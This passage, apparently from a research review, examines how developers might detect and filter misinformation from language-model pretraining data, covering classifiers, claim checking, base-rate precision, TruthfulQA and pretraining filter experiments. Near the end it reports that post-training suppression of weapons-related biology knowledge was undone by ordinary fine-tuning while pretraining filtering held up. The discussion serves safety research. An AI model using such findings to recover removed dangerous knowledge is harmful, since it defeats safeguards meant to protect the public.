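A site's rating can miss false content on individual pages. The misleading article about 183 arsonists, for example, appeared in The Australian, a national newspaper. Ratings are even less informative for platforms such as Reddit, where millions of people write under one domain. Readers' comments also get the rating of the site they appear on, though few comments remain after the corpus is processed. Outdated pages on good sites also go undetected.

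### Classifiers that read the page

A page classifier takes the text itself as input, but it can only learn what its labels measure. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a model with 1 billion parameters to give articles a reliability score between 0.1 and 1. They had no verdict on the truth of each of their 140,000 articles, so they calculated the labels:

label = site's rating × share of information left after deliberate damage

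Each article's label was its site's rating, which came from three rating organisations, multiplied by a fraction if the text had been damaged. The damage included changing numbers (a fraction of 0.50), reducing words to their stems (0.62) and adding stray punctuation (0.92). An article from a site rated 0.9 would get 0.45 with changed numbers and 0.56 with stemmed words, although stemming changes no facts. An undamaged article from the same site would get 0.9 whether or not it was true. A model could do well on such labels by recognising damaged text and the style of highly rated sites.

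Quality filters have a similar weakness. To make one, developers have a large language model score sample pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then train a much smaller model to predict the scores. They typically keep pages that score at least 3. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. All three filters they tested gave the rewritten pages higher scores. The average rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, and between 5 and 7 per cent of the rewritten pages passed a filter that had rejected the originals.

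The pages were a random sample of the web, not known falsehoods, and the rewriting may have introduced some errors. Still, if style alone can get a page through the filter, it can presumably get a false page through too. A filter might remove some misinformation because it is badly written, but nothing in the style of state newspapers or polished health sites would lead it to reject them.

The small filter seems to have inherited part of the problem from the large model. Human raters scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the large model had. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose these pages because rewriting had changed their scores the most, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

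Larger classifiers may make better judgements, but they take more computing time. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report by the Russian company Yandex, describes a search for pages rich in facts. Running a classifier with 8 billion parameters over the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), or more than $400,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. If the corpus had ten billion pages, each page would take about 0.07 seconds of processor time and cost about $0.00004.

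Yandex used a cascade in which smaller classifiers discarded most pages, so the large one had to process only about 5 per cent of the corpus. This reduced the compute needed by more than a factor of ten and kept about 95 per cent of the relevant pages. The classifiers selected for factual content without checking whether it was true. A cascade for finding falsehoods might work less well, because the smaller classifiers could easily miss a false claim in a well-written page.

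### Checking claims against evidence

The most thorough method splits a page into separate claims and looks for evidence on each. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) describes a system that turns a claim into a search query, retrieves five web documents and uses a classifier to determine whether they support or contradict the claim. A page with 20 claims would require 20 searches and 100 retrieved documents. If each document were as long as the page, the system would process about 100 times as much text as a page classifier does. A billion such pages would require 20 billion searches. No one seems to have published the cost of checking an entire pretraining corpus this way.

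Retrieval is necessary because many claims cannot be judged from their wording alone. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) collected 75 misinformation datasets and had eight people and a language model assess claims from 29 of them. All nine judged that at least half the claims could not be verified without a search. In most of the datasets, more than a quarter could not be verified even with one. For example, nobody can check "The senator said the earth is flat" without knowing which senator is meant.

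This problem affects whole web pages less because they provide more context. Thibault and colleagues found that paragraphs were usually easier to judge than single claims. But splitting a page into claims can remove that context, unless the program also fills in names and dates.

They also tested GPT-4 on 24 of the datasets with and without web search. Search raised its F1 score on 14 and lowered it on 10, and the scores with search ranged from 31 to 91 per cent. Some of the apparent errors come from the datasets' labels. In one dataset, reviewers examined 100 answers marked wrong and agreed that the reasoning in 55 was valid. In another, the model was marked wrong on the claim "Vietnam is a place" because its answer disputed the claim on the grounds that Vietnam is a country.

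More recently, *To Lie or Not to Lie?* reported that accuracy stayed low where evidence is scarce, in languages with little text on the web such as Igbo. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that language models made more errors on factual statements than on opinions, and warns that tests with English political claims may make the models look more reliable than they are. A web search may also return the falsehood being checked, as in the data voids that Pravda's articles fill.

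People find the task hard too. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), two annotators checked 150 of the misleading news items that researchers had generated with language models. They classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as false. On the 60 items that both annotators judged, their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa tends to be low when most items fall into one category, so this figure may exaggerate the disagreement. Still, a developer cannot expect a program to reproduce verdicts on which people disagree.

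### One billion documents

Even an accurate classifier makes many mistakes when false documents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 per cent of a billion documents contain a false claim, and that a classifier flags 90 per cent of these and 5 per cent of the accurate ones.

| | Flagged | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claim (10 million) | 9 million | 1 million |
| Accurate (990 million) | 49.5 million | 940.5 million |

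The classifier flags 58.5 million documents, of which only 15 per cent contain a false claim. In general, if p is the share of false documents, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 to 0.9 per cent for half of the flags here to be correct. A second classifier with the same error rates could raise the precision to 77 per cent by rechecking the flagged documents, but only if the two classifiers' mistakes were unrelated. The knowledge-graph check on medical answers had the same difficulty with rare errors.

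In *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (2025), a language model's labels differed from human labels on 6 of 100 Reddit posts. That is good agreement, but a program that labelled every document accurate would be wrong on only 1 in 100 in a corpus where 1 per cent of documents are false.

*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested 21 language models on posts about cancer that people had already labelled. The researchers chose GPT-4o and Gemini 3.0 Flash over the newer GPT-5.5, which had a slightly higher F1 score but cost more and generally missed more misinformation. Both chosen models had an F1 score of about 0.89 and a recall of 98 per cent, which implies that about 82 per cent of their flags were correct. The researchers then ran them on 133,813 Reddit posts. GPT-4o flagged 2,933 and Gemini flagged 3,680, but only 1,730 posts were on both lists.

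These counts limit how precise the models could have been. If each model missed only 2 per cent of the misinformation, at least 96 per cent of it must be among the 1,730 posts that both flagged, so there were at most about 1,800 misinformation posts in total. In that case, at most 60 per cent of GPT-4o's flags and 48 per cent of Gemini's were correct. If more of the flags were correct, the models must have missed more misinformation than their test scores suggested.

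The value of p for a web corpus is unknown. Carragher and colleagues applied their site classifier to 3,241 domains from Common Crawl, and it labelled 0.1 per cent of them, about three sites, as unreliable. This figure is rough and is a share of sites, not pages. If 0.1 per cent of documents were false, the precision in the illustration would drop below 2 per cent.

A larger share of the classifier's flags would be correct within a contested topic. Among the documents in Dolma that take a side on whether vaccines are linked to autism, 31 per cent support the link, so about 89 per cent of flags would be correct at the same error rates. A developer could therefore select documents on known topics first and classify only those. However, the false alarm rate would probably be above 5 per cent, because documents that reject the link resemble those that support it.

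### The accurate pages a filter deletes

False alarms tend to be concentrated on particular kinds of page, so the 49.5 million accurate documents lost out of 990 million are probably not a random sample. If they were, losing them might not matter, since developers already discard many more for other reasons.

A filter for false claims may remove debunkings, because they repeat the claims they reject. A program that splits "Some people say that vaccines contain microchips, but they do not" into claims could easily extract the myth without the denial. In one dataset that Thibault and colleagues examined, the words "vaccines" and "pfizer" consistently appeared in statements labelled false, so a classifier trained on it might rely on those words and reject accurate pages about vaccines. A filter may also delete novels, satire, court reports and histories of medicine because of the false sentences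 in them.

Deleting debunkings can undo the benefit of deleting myths. If a filter removes a share r of the documents that support a false claim and a share d of those that reject it, then

new odds of support = old odds × (1 − r)/(1 − d)

Dolma has about 46,000 documents that support a link between vaccines and autism and 100,000 that reject it, so the support ratio, the share of these documents that support the link, is 31 per cent. A filter that removed 90 per cent of the supporting documents and 5 per cent of the rejecting ones would reduce the ratio to 5 per cent. Removing 90 per cent of both would leave it at 31 per cent. Removing 90 per cent of the supporting documents and 95 per cent of the rejecting ones would raise it to 48 per cent, even though the corpus would contain far fewer false documents.

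Ordinary filters already remove useful facts from training data. Researchers at Yandex looked for web pages that helped a model answer factual questions and found that only 35 per cent of them had reached the final training corpus. Filters had discarded another 24 per cent, and the remaining 41 per cent had never been in the raw data. A truth filter would remove more, especially new discoveries and local facts for which a search finds little evidence.

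An alternative is to remove only the false sentence from a page. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a procedure that deletes unsupported claims from a text and uses a language model to join the remaining ones. The researchers applied it to a small fine-tuning set. Applying it to a whole corpus would require computation for rewriting as well as checking, and the rewriting could introduce new errors.

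### Searching for claims that are already known

Once a corpus is indexed, each search takes little compute. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) presents tools for counting and searching text in large corpora. A developer can collect documents about a known myth with these tools and then classify them, much as Jia and colleagues did with their twelve medical claims.

Infini-gram, another search engine for training text, uses a suffix array. This is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the program compares it with the text at the middle of the list, keeps the half where the phrase would be, and repeats. With 4.6 trillion tokens, as in OLMo 2's training data, this takes about 42 steps.

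OLMoTrace uses infini-gram to trace a model's answer back to its training data. It finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps those made up of the least common words and retrieves up to ten documents for each. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user can select a statement about when Seattle's Space Needle was built and open the web pages that contain the same words. The user still has to judge whether those pages are reliable.

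Word-for-word matching fails when a document makes the same claim in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows this with computer code. After the researchers renamed parts of the code, OLMoTrace, which matches word for word, was much worse than a competing method at finding the source of passages longer than 15 tokens. A myth that hundreds of bloggers have each told in their own way would be hard to trace for the same reason.

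None of these tools can find a false claim that nobody has thought to look for. A wrong answer from a trained model can suggest what to search for, but someone first has to notice that it is wrong. The documents that OLMoTrace then retrieves may not have caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that they did. To find out whether a set of documents causes a false answer, researchers have to train a model without them.

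## Whether filtering misinformation lowers imitative falsehoods

Finding false pages in a corpus takes a lot of computation, and any filter also deletes some accurate pages. Developers would be more willing to filter misinformation if they knew that the resulting model would repeat fewer common myths. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether it would. The available evidence comes from a well-known set of questions about myths and from pretraining experiments with other kinds of filtering.

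### How TruthfulQA chose its questions

Lin and colleagues published TruthfulQA in 2021. Its 817 questions have a median length of nine words and cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The researchers first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. They tried these on the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and threw out the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 based on what they had learned about the model's weaknesses, and included these without trying them on the model first.

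The researchers judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. "No comment" counts as true, so a model that always gave that answer would score 100 per cent for truth. A person with internet access gave true answers 94 per cent of the time. GPT-3's best score was 58 per cent, with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. The table shows its results with the ordinary prompt. The last column is the average truth score, out of 100, on the 380 questions that the researchers had not tried on GPT-3 beforehand.

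| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | Truth score, untried questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 37.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 31.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 25.8 |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 28.4 |

The study's best-known finding is that larger models gave fewer true answers. Lin and colleagues favor the explanation that larger models are better at predicting human text, including its myths. But the smallest model did well partly because its answers contained little information. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. It gave fewer answers that were both true and informative than the larger models did.

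How the researchers chose the questions also made the largest model look worse. On questions they had not already tried on that model, it did slightly better than the next largest, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

Question selection does not explain the whole pattern. The researchers did not select questions against GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two related families of open models, yet the largest model was 17 percentage points less truthful than the smallest. They also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better on these versions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. Many of the false answers were therefore probably imitative falsehoods, but the test cannot identify which pages the models learned them from.

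### Why a score reveals little about the corpus

An appendix to the study covers newer models, including Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters whose developers had filtered its pretraining data more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the largest Gopher models improved with size, though very slowly. So did InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human preferences, and a model that Anthropic had trained to behave as if a prompt were always asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that extra training, Anthropic's model got worse with size, as earlier models had. Since training after pretraining could reverse the trend on its own, and there was no unfiltered Gopher for comparison, the Gopher result is hardly evidence that filtering reduces imitative falsehoods.

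TruthfulQA is an even weaker guide to the training data of current models. Its questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so newer corpora may contain them. Post-training can also correct a model's answer about a famous myth, even if the pretrained model still gives the false one. More than half of the questions target the weaknesses of a single model from 2020, and a model from 2026 may repeat different myths.

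Some of the reference answers are also open to dispute. An outside checker disagreed with them on 7 of 100 questions, and the researchers marked 6 per cent of another person's answers false. They suspect that the outsiders were wrong in some of these cases. This much disagreement hardly matters when the best model scores 58 per cent, but it could easily exceed the differences between models that score above 90 per cent.

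Small open models have had plenty of room to improve. Raza and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model from 2024, scored 44.7 per cent before their immunisation training. If a large commercial chatbot scores much higher, cleaner data could be a reason, but so could its size, its post-training or its having seen the questions.

### The missing experiment

To test whether filtering misinformation makes a model assert fewer common falsehoods, researchers would train two models that differ only in whether their pretraining data includes pages asserting those falsehoods. Both models need the same architecture, amount of text and post-training, so the researchers would have to replace the deleted pages with text unrelated to the falsehoods. A third model, with an equal number of randomly chosen pages replaced instead, would show how much the answers change for unrelated reasons.

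If a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data, we can calculate how much filtering would help. In the mirror example, 300 documents continue with broken glass and 100 with bad luck. If a filter removes 90 of the 100 false documents and none of the true ones, the probability of the false answer falls from 25 per cent to 10/310, or about 3 per cent. Users who get sampled answers would notice a large improvement.

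TruthfulQA would show no improvement, because its main test uses greedy decoding and the true answer, "broken glass", was already the most probable before filtering. If 60 of every 100 documents supported a myth instead, the same filter would leave 6 of them among 46 documents. The myth's probability would fall from 60 per cent to 13 per cent, and greedy decoding would switch from always giving the false answer to always giving the true one. A greedy test would therefore exaggerate the benefit for myths that most documents support and show none for the others. Researchers could avoid this by sampling many answers to each question.

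They would also need many questions. With 817 questions, two equally truthful models could differ by up to about five points by chance if they made their mistakes on different questions. Half of the questions should concern true claims, to detect a model that has just become more inclined to deny things.

Answer length matters too, since a model that writes less also makes fewer false claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, which removes unsupported claims from fine-tuning data, includes extra filtering to control for length. When nothing factual remains in a training answer, the procedure replaces it with a refusal. That may be sensible for an assistant, but it also teaches the model to decline, and an experiment on pretraining would have to separate this effect from that of cleaner text.

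### Filters for quality and toxicity

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, used a design fairly close to this one but filtered other kinds of unwanted text. They pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, changing one feature of the corpus at a time. Their quality filter favoured pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Their toxicity filter removed pages that a classifier rated as profane, insulting or threatening. They also reversed both filters, removing the pages rated highest in quality or lowest in toxicity.

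The table shows how some of the filters on C4 changed the average score on a large collection of question-answering tests, compared with training on all of C4.

| Pages removed | Share of C4 kept | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest quality, mildest filter | 91% | +2.5 |
| Lowest quality, strictest filter | 46% | +0.7 |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1 |
| Most toxic, mildest filter | 98% | +0.2 |
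| Most toxic, strictest filter | 61% | −2.7 |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7 |

Removing more than half of the corpus for low quality still left the model slightly better at answering questions. The effect varied by subject, with gains of about 6 on biomedical and academic questions at the mildest setting but losses on questions about books at every setting. The overall improvement is mildly encouraging for deleting false pages, since it shows that a model can improve even with less text to learn from.

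However, these tests do not measure whether a model repeats myths. The researchers fine-tuned every model on each kind of task before testing it, and none of the tests they describe targets common misconceptions. Many test reading comprehension, where the question comes with a passage containing the answer. A model could gain 2.5 on such tests and still repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. The quality filter also did not check facts, so it may have kept well-written falsehoods and removed clumsy but accurate pages.

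The toxicity results give more reason to worry about filtering out misinformation. Stricter filtering made the models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at identifying it, even after fine-tuning for that task. The models trained with the reversed filter, which removed the least toxic pages, identified it best. If misinformation behaves the same way, a model trained without it would repeat fewer myths but also recognise fewer of them. Some of the loss may be due to the smaller amount of training text, because the study had no comparison model trained on a random selection of the same size to rule this out.

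In this study, the researchers also pretrained four models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned each on tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers. Models did worse when their pretraining data came from a different period than the test, even after full fine-tuning on examples from the test year. A one-year mismatch in pretraining lowered performance about a seventh as much as a one-year mismatch in fine-tuning. Pretraining data can evidently have effects that later training does not remove, though in this case the effect was small.

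### Removing a body of knowledge

Filtering had a much larger effect in a study of dangerous biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some with text related to biological weapons and some without it. They wanted models that would still lack this knowledge if someone later tried to train it into them.

Their filter first looked for technical terms from a list. It kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, and such documents made up more than 90 per cent of the corpus. The simpler version of the filter deleted the rest, while the more careful version deleted only those that a small classifier flagged. Even when the researchers used the classifier throughout, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

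The table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the second column, the researchers gave the model all four options together. For the third, they scored each option separately, which makes it harder to guess by comparing the options. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent.

| Filter | Weapons-related biology, options together | Weapons-related biology, options separate | General knowledge (MMLU) |
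| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Word list only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |

On the harder version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They still scored well below the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps of further training to restore the knowledge, using 305 million tokens of relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which suppresses knowledge after pretraining by scrambling a model's internal processing of the subject. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly reversed that suppression, even though it wasn't meant to restore the knowledge.

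This is the best evidence for removing misinformation from pretraining data. If post-training only suppresses a myth, a company that fine-tunes the model could accidentally restore it, which can't happen if the model never learned the myth.

This filter removes text about a subject whether the text is right or wrong. If a developer used the same method on vaccines and autism, the word list would catch both the pages that assert a link and the pages that reject it. The support ratio would hardly change, and the model would know less about the whole question. Ignorance is the goal when the subject is weapons, so a random guess counts as a success there, but a model that guesses between yes and no about a myth is wrong half the time.

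O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can suppress precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not general propensities such as toxicity, which a model can show without knowing anything in particular. Misinformation seems to involve both knowledge and propensities. For example, a model has to pick up the specific claim that the Gerson diet cures cancer somewhere, while going along with a questioner's false premise is a propensity. If the distinction is right, filtering would reduce the first kind of error more than the second. This is still a hypothesis, which the researchers formed after comparing their results with those of others.

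The filtered models could also use forbidden information when it appeared in the prompt. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model trained on perfectly accurate text could likewise repeat a hoax found in a web search. *The SMeL Test* (2025) places reliable and unreliable sources in a model's prompt and finds that models do not consistently favour the reliable source when the two conflict, although models that reason before answering do better.

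O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding misinformation to their filtered corpus, hoping it would make correct biology harder to learn. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with subtle errors in one version and glaring errors in another. Neither version was clearly better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better, and that corrupting each document separately left no consistent false story to learn. The second explanation agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that consistency makes synthetic documents effective. If the same holds for web text, a developer would gain more by removing myths that many pages repeat in the same form than by removing scattered mistakes.

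### Adding toxic text to make it easier to suppress

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that filtering can be counterproductive once post-training is taken into account. They trained 1-billion-parameter versions of OLMo on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up 0 to 25 per cent of the total.

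Their reasoning concerns how a network stores concepts. A concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal activations. There are more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. For a concept i with direction vᵢ, a vector of length 1, the researchers define entanglement as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

which is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. When a concept is highly entangled, suppressing it also disturbs something else. In a toy network with 12 concepts and only 4 dimensions, a rare concept became less entangled as the researchers added more examples of it. They expected toxicity to behave in the same way.

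They then tried several methods of making the OLMo models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction as it generates text. The table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the model trained on a corpus that was 10 per cent 4chan. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and a higher loss on ordinary web text means more damage to the model's general ability.

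| Method | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before correction, the model trained with 4chan text was more toxic than the C4-only model, but after correction it was less toxic with every method. Strong steering reduced its toxicity score to 2.6 but raised its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means its perplexity on ordinary text rose by 84 per cent. Weak steering gives a better comparison, since it left the model less than half as toxic as the C4-only model with almost no increase in loss. Adding more than 10 per cent 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again, though still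 less toxic than the C4-only model.

A developer probably could not use false pages in the same way. Toxicity usually shows in the words themselves, while a false sentence about fluoride can look exactly like a true one. Steering a model away from falsehood requires a direction in its activations that separates false statements from true ones. In the experiments by Slocum and colleagues, an ordinary probe classified most planted false claims as true, so steering towards "true" might strengthen the false claims that a model has absorbed most fully. The method is more likely to work on misinformation with a recognisable style, such as advertisements for miracle cures.

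The starting points also differ. C4 contained very little toxic text, so the researchers were adding something the model had hardly seen. But C4 already contains medical myths, as the counts by Jia and colleagues show, and presumably every large web corpus does too. A model may need some exposure to misinformation to recognise it, but that would not justify adding more, or even keeping all that is there. Li and colleagues leave open whether their result extends beyond toxicity.

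### The case for and against removal

People who favour removing misinformation can argue that a model does not learn to predict a claim it has never seen. Removal would also benefit the pretrained model, which other developers may download and tune, and the biology results suggest that the benefit would survive further training. Removal also does not require developers to anticipate how users might bring up a myth, as post-training does.

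Raza and colleagues object to filtering because a model whose training data omits certain falsehoods does not learn to refuse them. They propose instead to train models on falsehoods labelled as such. The toxicity experiments lend their objection some indirect support, because filtering weakened the models' ability to identify toxic text. But exposure alone is evidently not enough, since the models in *The SMeL Test* had presumably been trained on a great deal of unreliable text and still failed to discount it consistently.

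The effect of filtering depends largely on how a model responds when a user mentions a myth it has never seen. It might accept the claim because it has seen no evidence against it, or reject the claim as unfamiliar. The tests with invented names are weak evidence for rejection, since the original Qwen3-8B treated names such as orrenite as fictional. But a myth usually connects two familiar things, such as vaccines and autism, so less of it is unfamiliar to the model.

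Each side could be right about a different kind of question. Jia and colleagues found endorsement rates of 10 per cent for direct questions and 31 per cent for questions that presupposed a medical myth. If filtering halved the first rate to 5 per cent and one user in five presupposed the myth, false answers would still fall overall unless the second rate rose above 51 per cent. If half of all users presupposed the myth, a rise to 36 per cent would cancel the benefit. A test that used only direct questions would miss any rise in the second rate.

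A model can also still learn about the myth after filtering. A developer could delete the pages that assert the myth and keep the ones that refute it, since a good refutation states the myth and explains what is wrong with it. The objection then applies mainly to filters that select pages by subject or keyword. Whether this works in practice depends on how often the classifier mislabels a refutation as an assertion.

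Developers could also keep the false pages and label them during pretraining. Li and colleagues tested this approach for toxicity, using a method by Prabhumoye and colleagues that puts a sentence before each training text stating whether it is toxic. To get inoffensive output, the user begins the prompt with the label for non-toxic text. On one set of prompts this lowered toxicity to 19.0, compared with 41.4 for the ordinary C4 model, but on another it made almost no difference (30.1 against 31.2). A similar label for reliability would let a model learn what unreliable pages contain without treating them as the default, but someone would still have to judge the reliability of every page.
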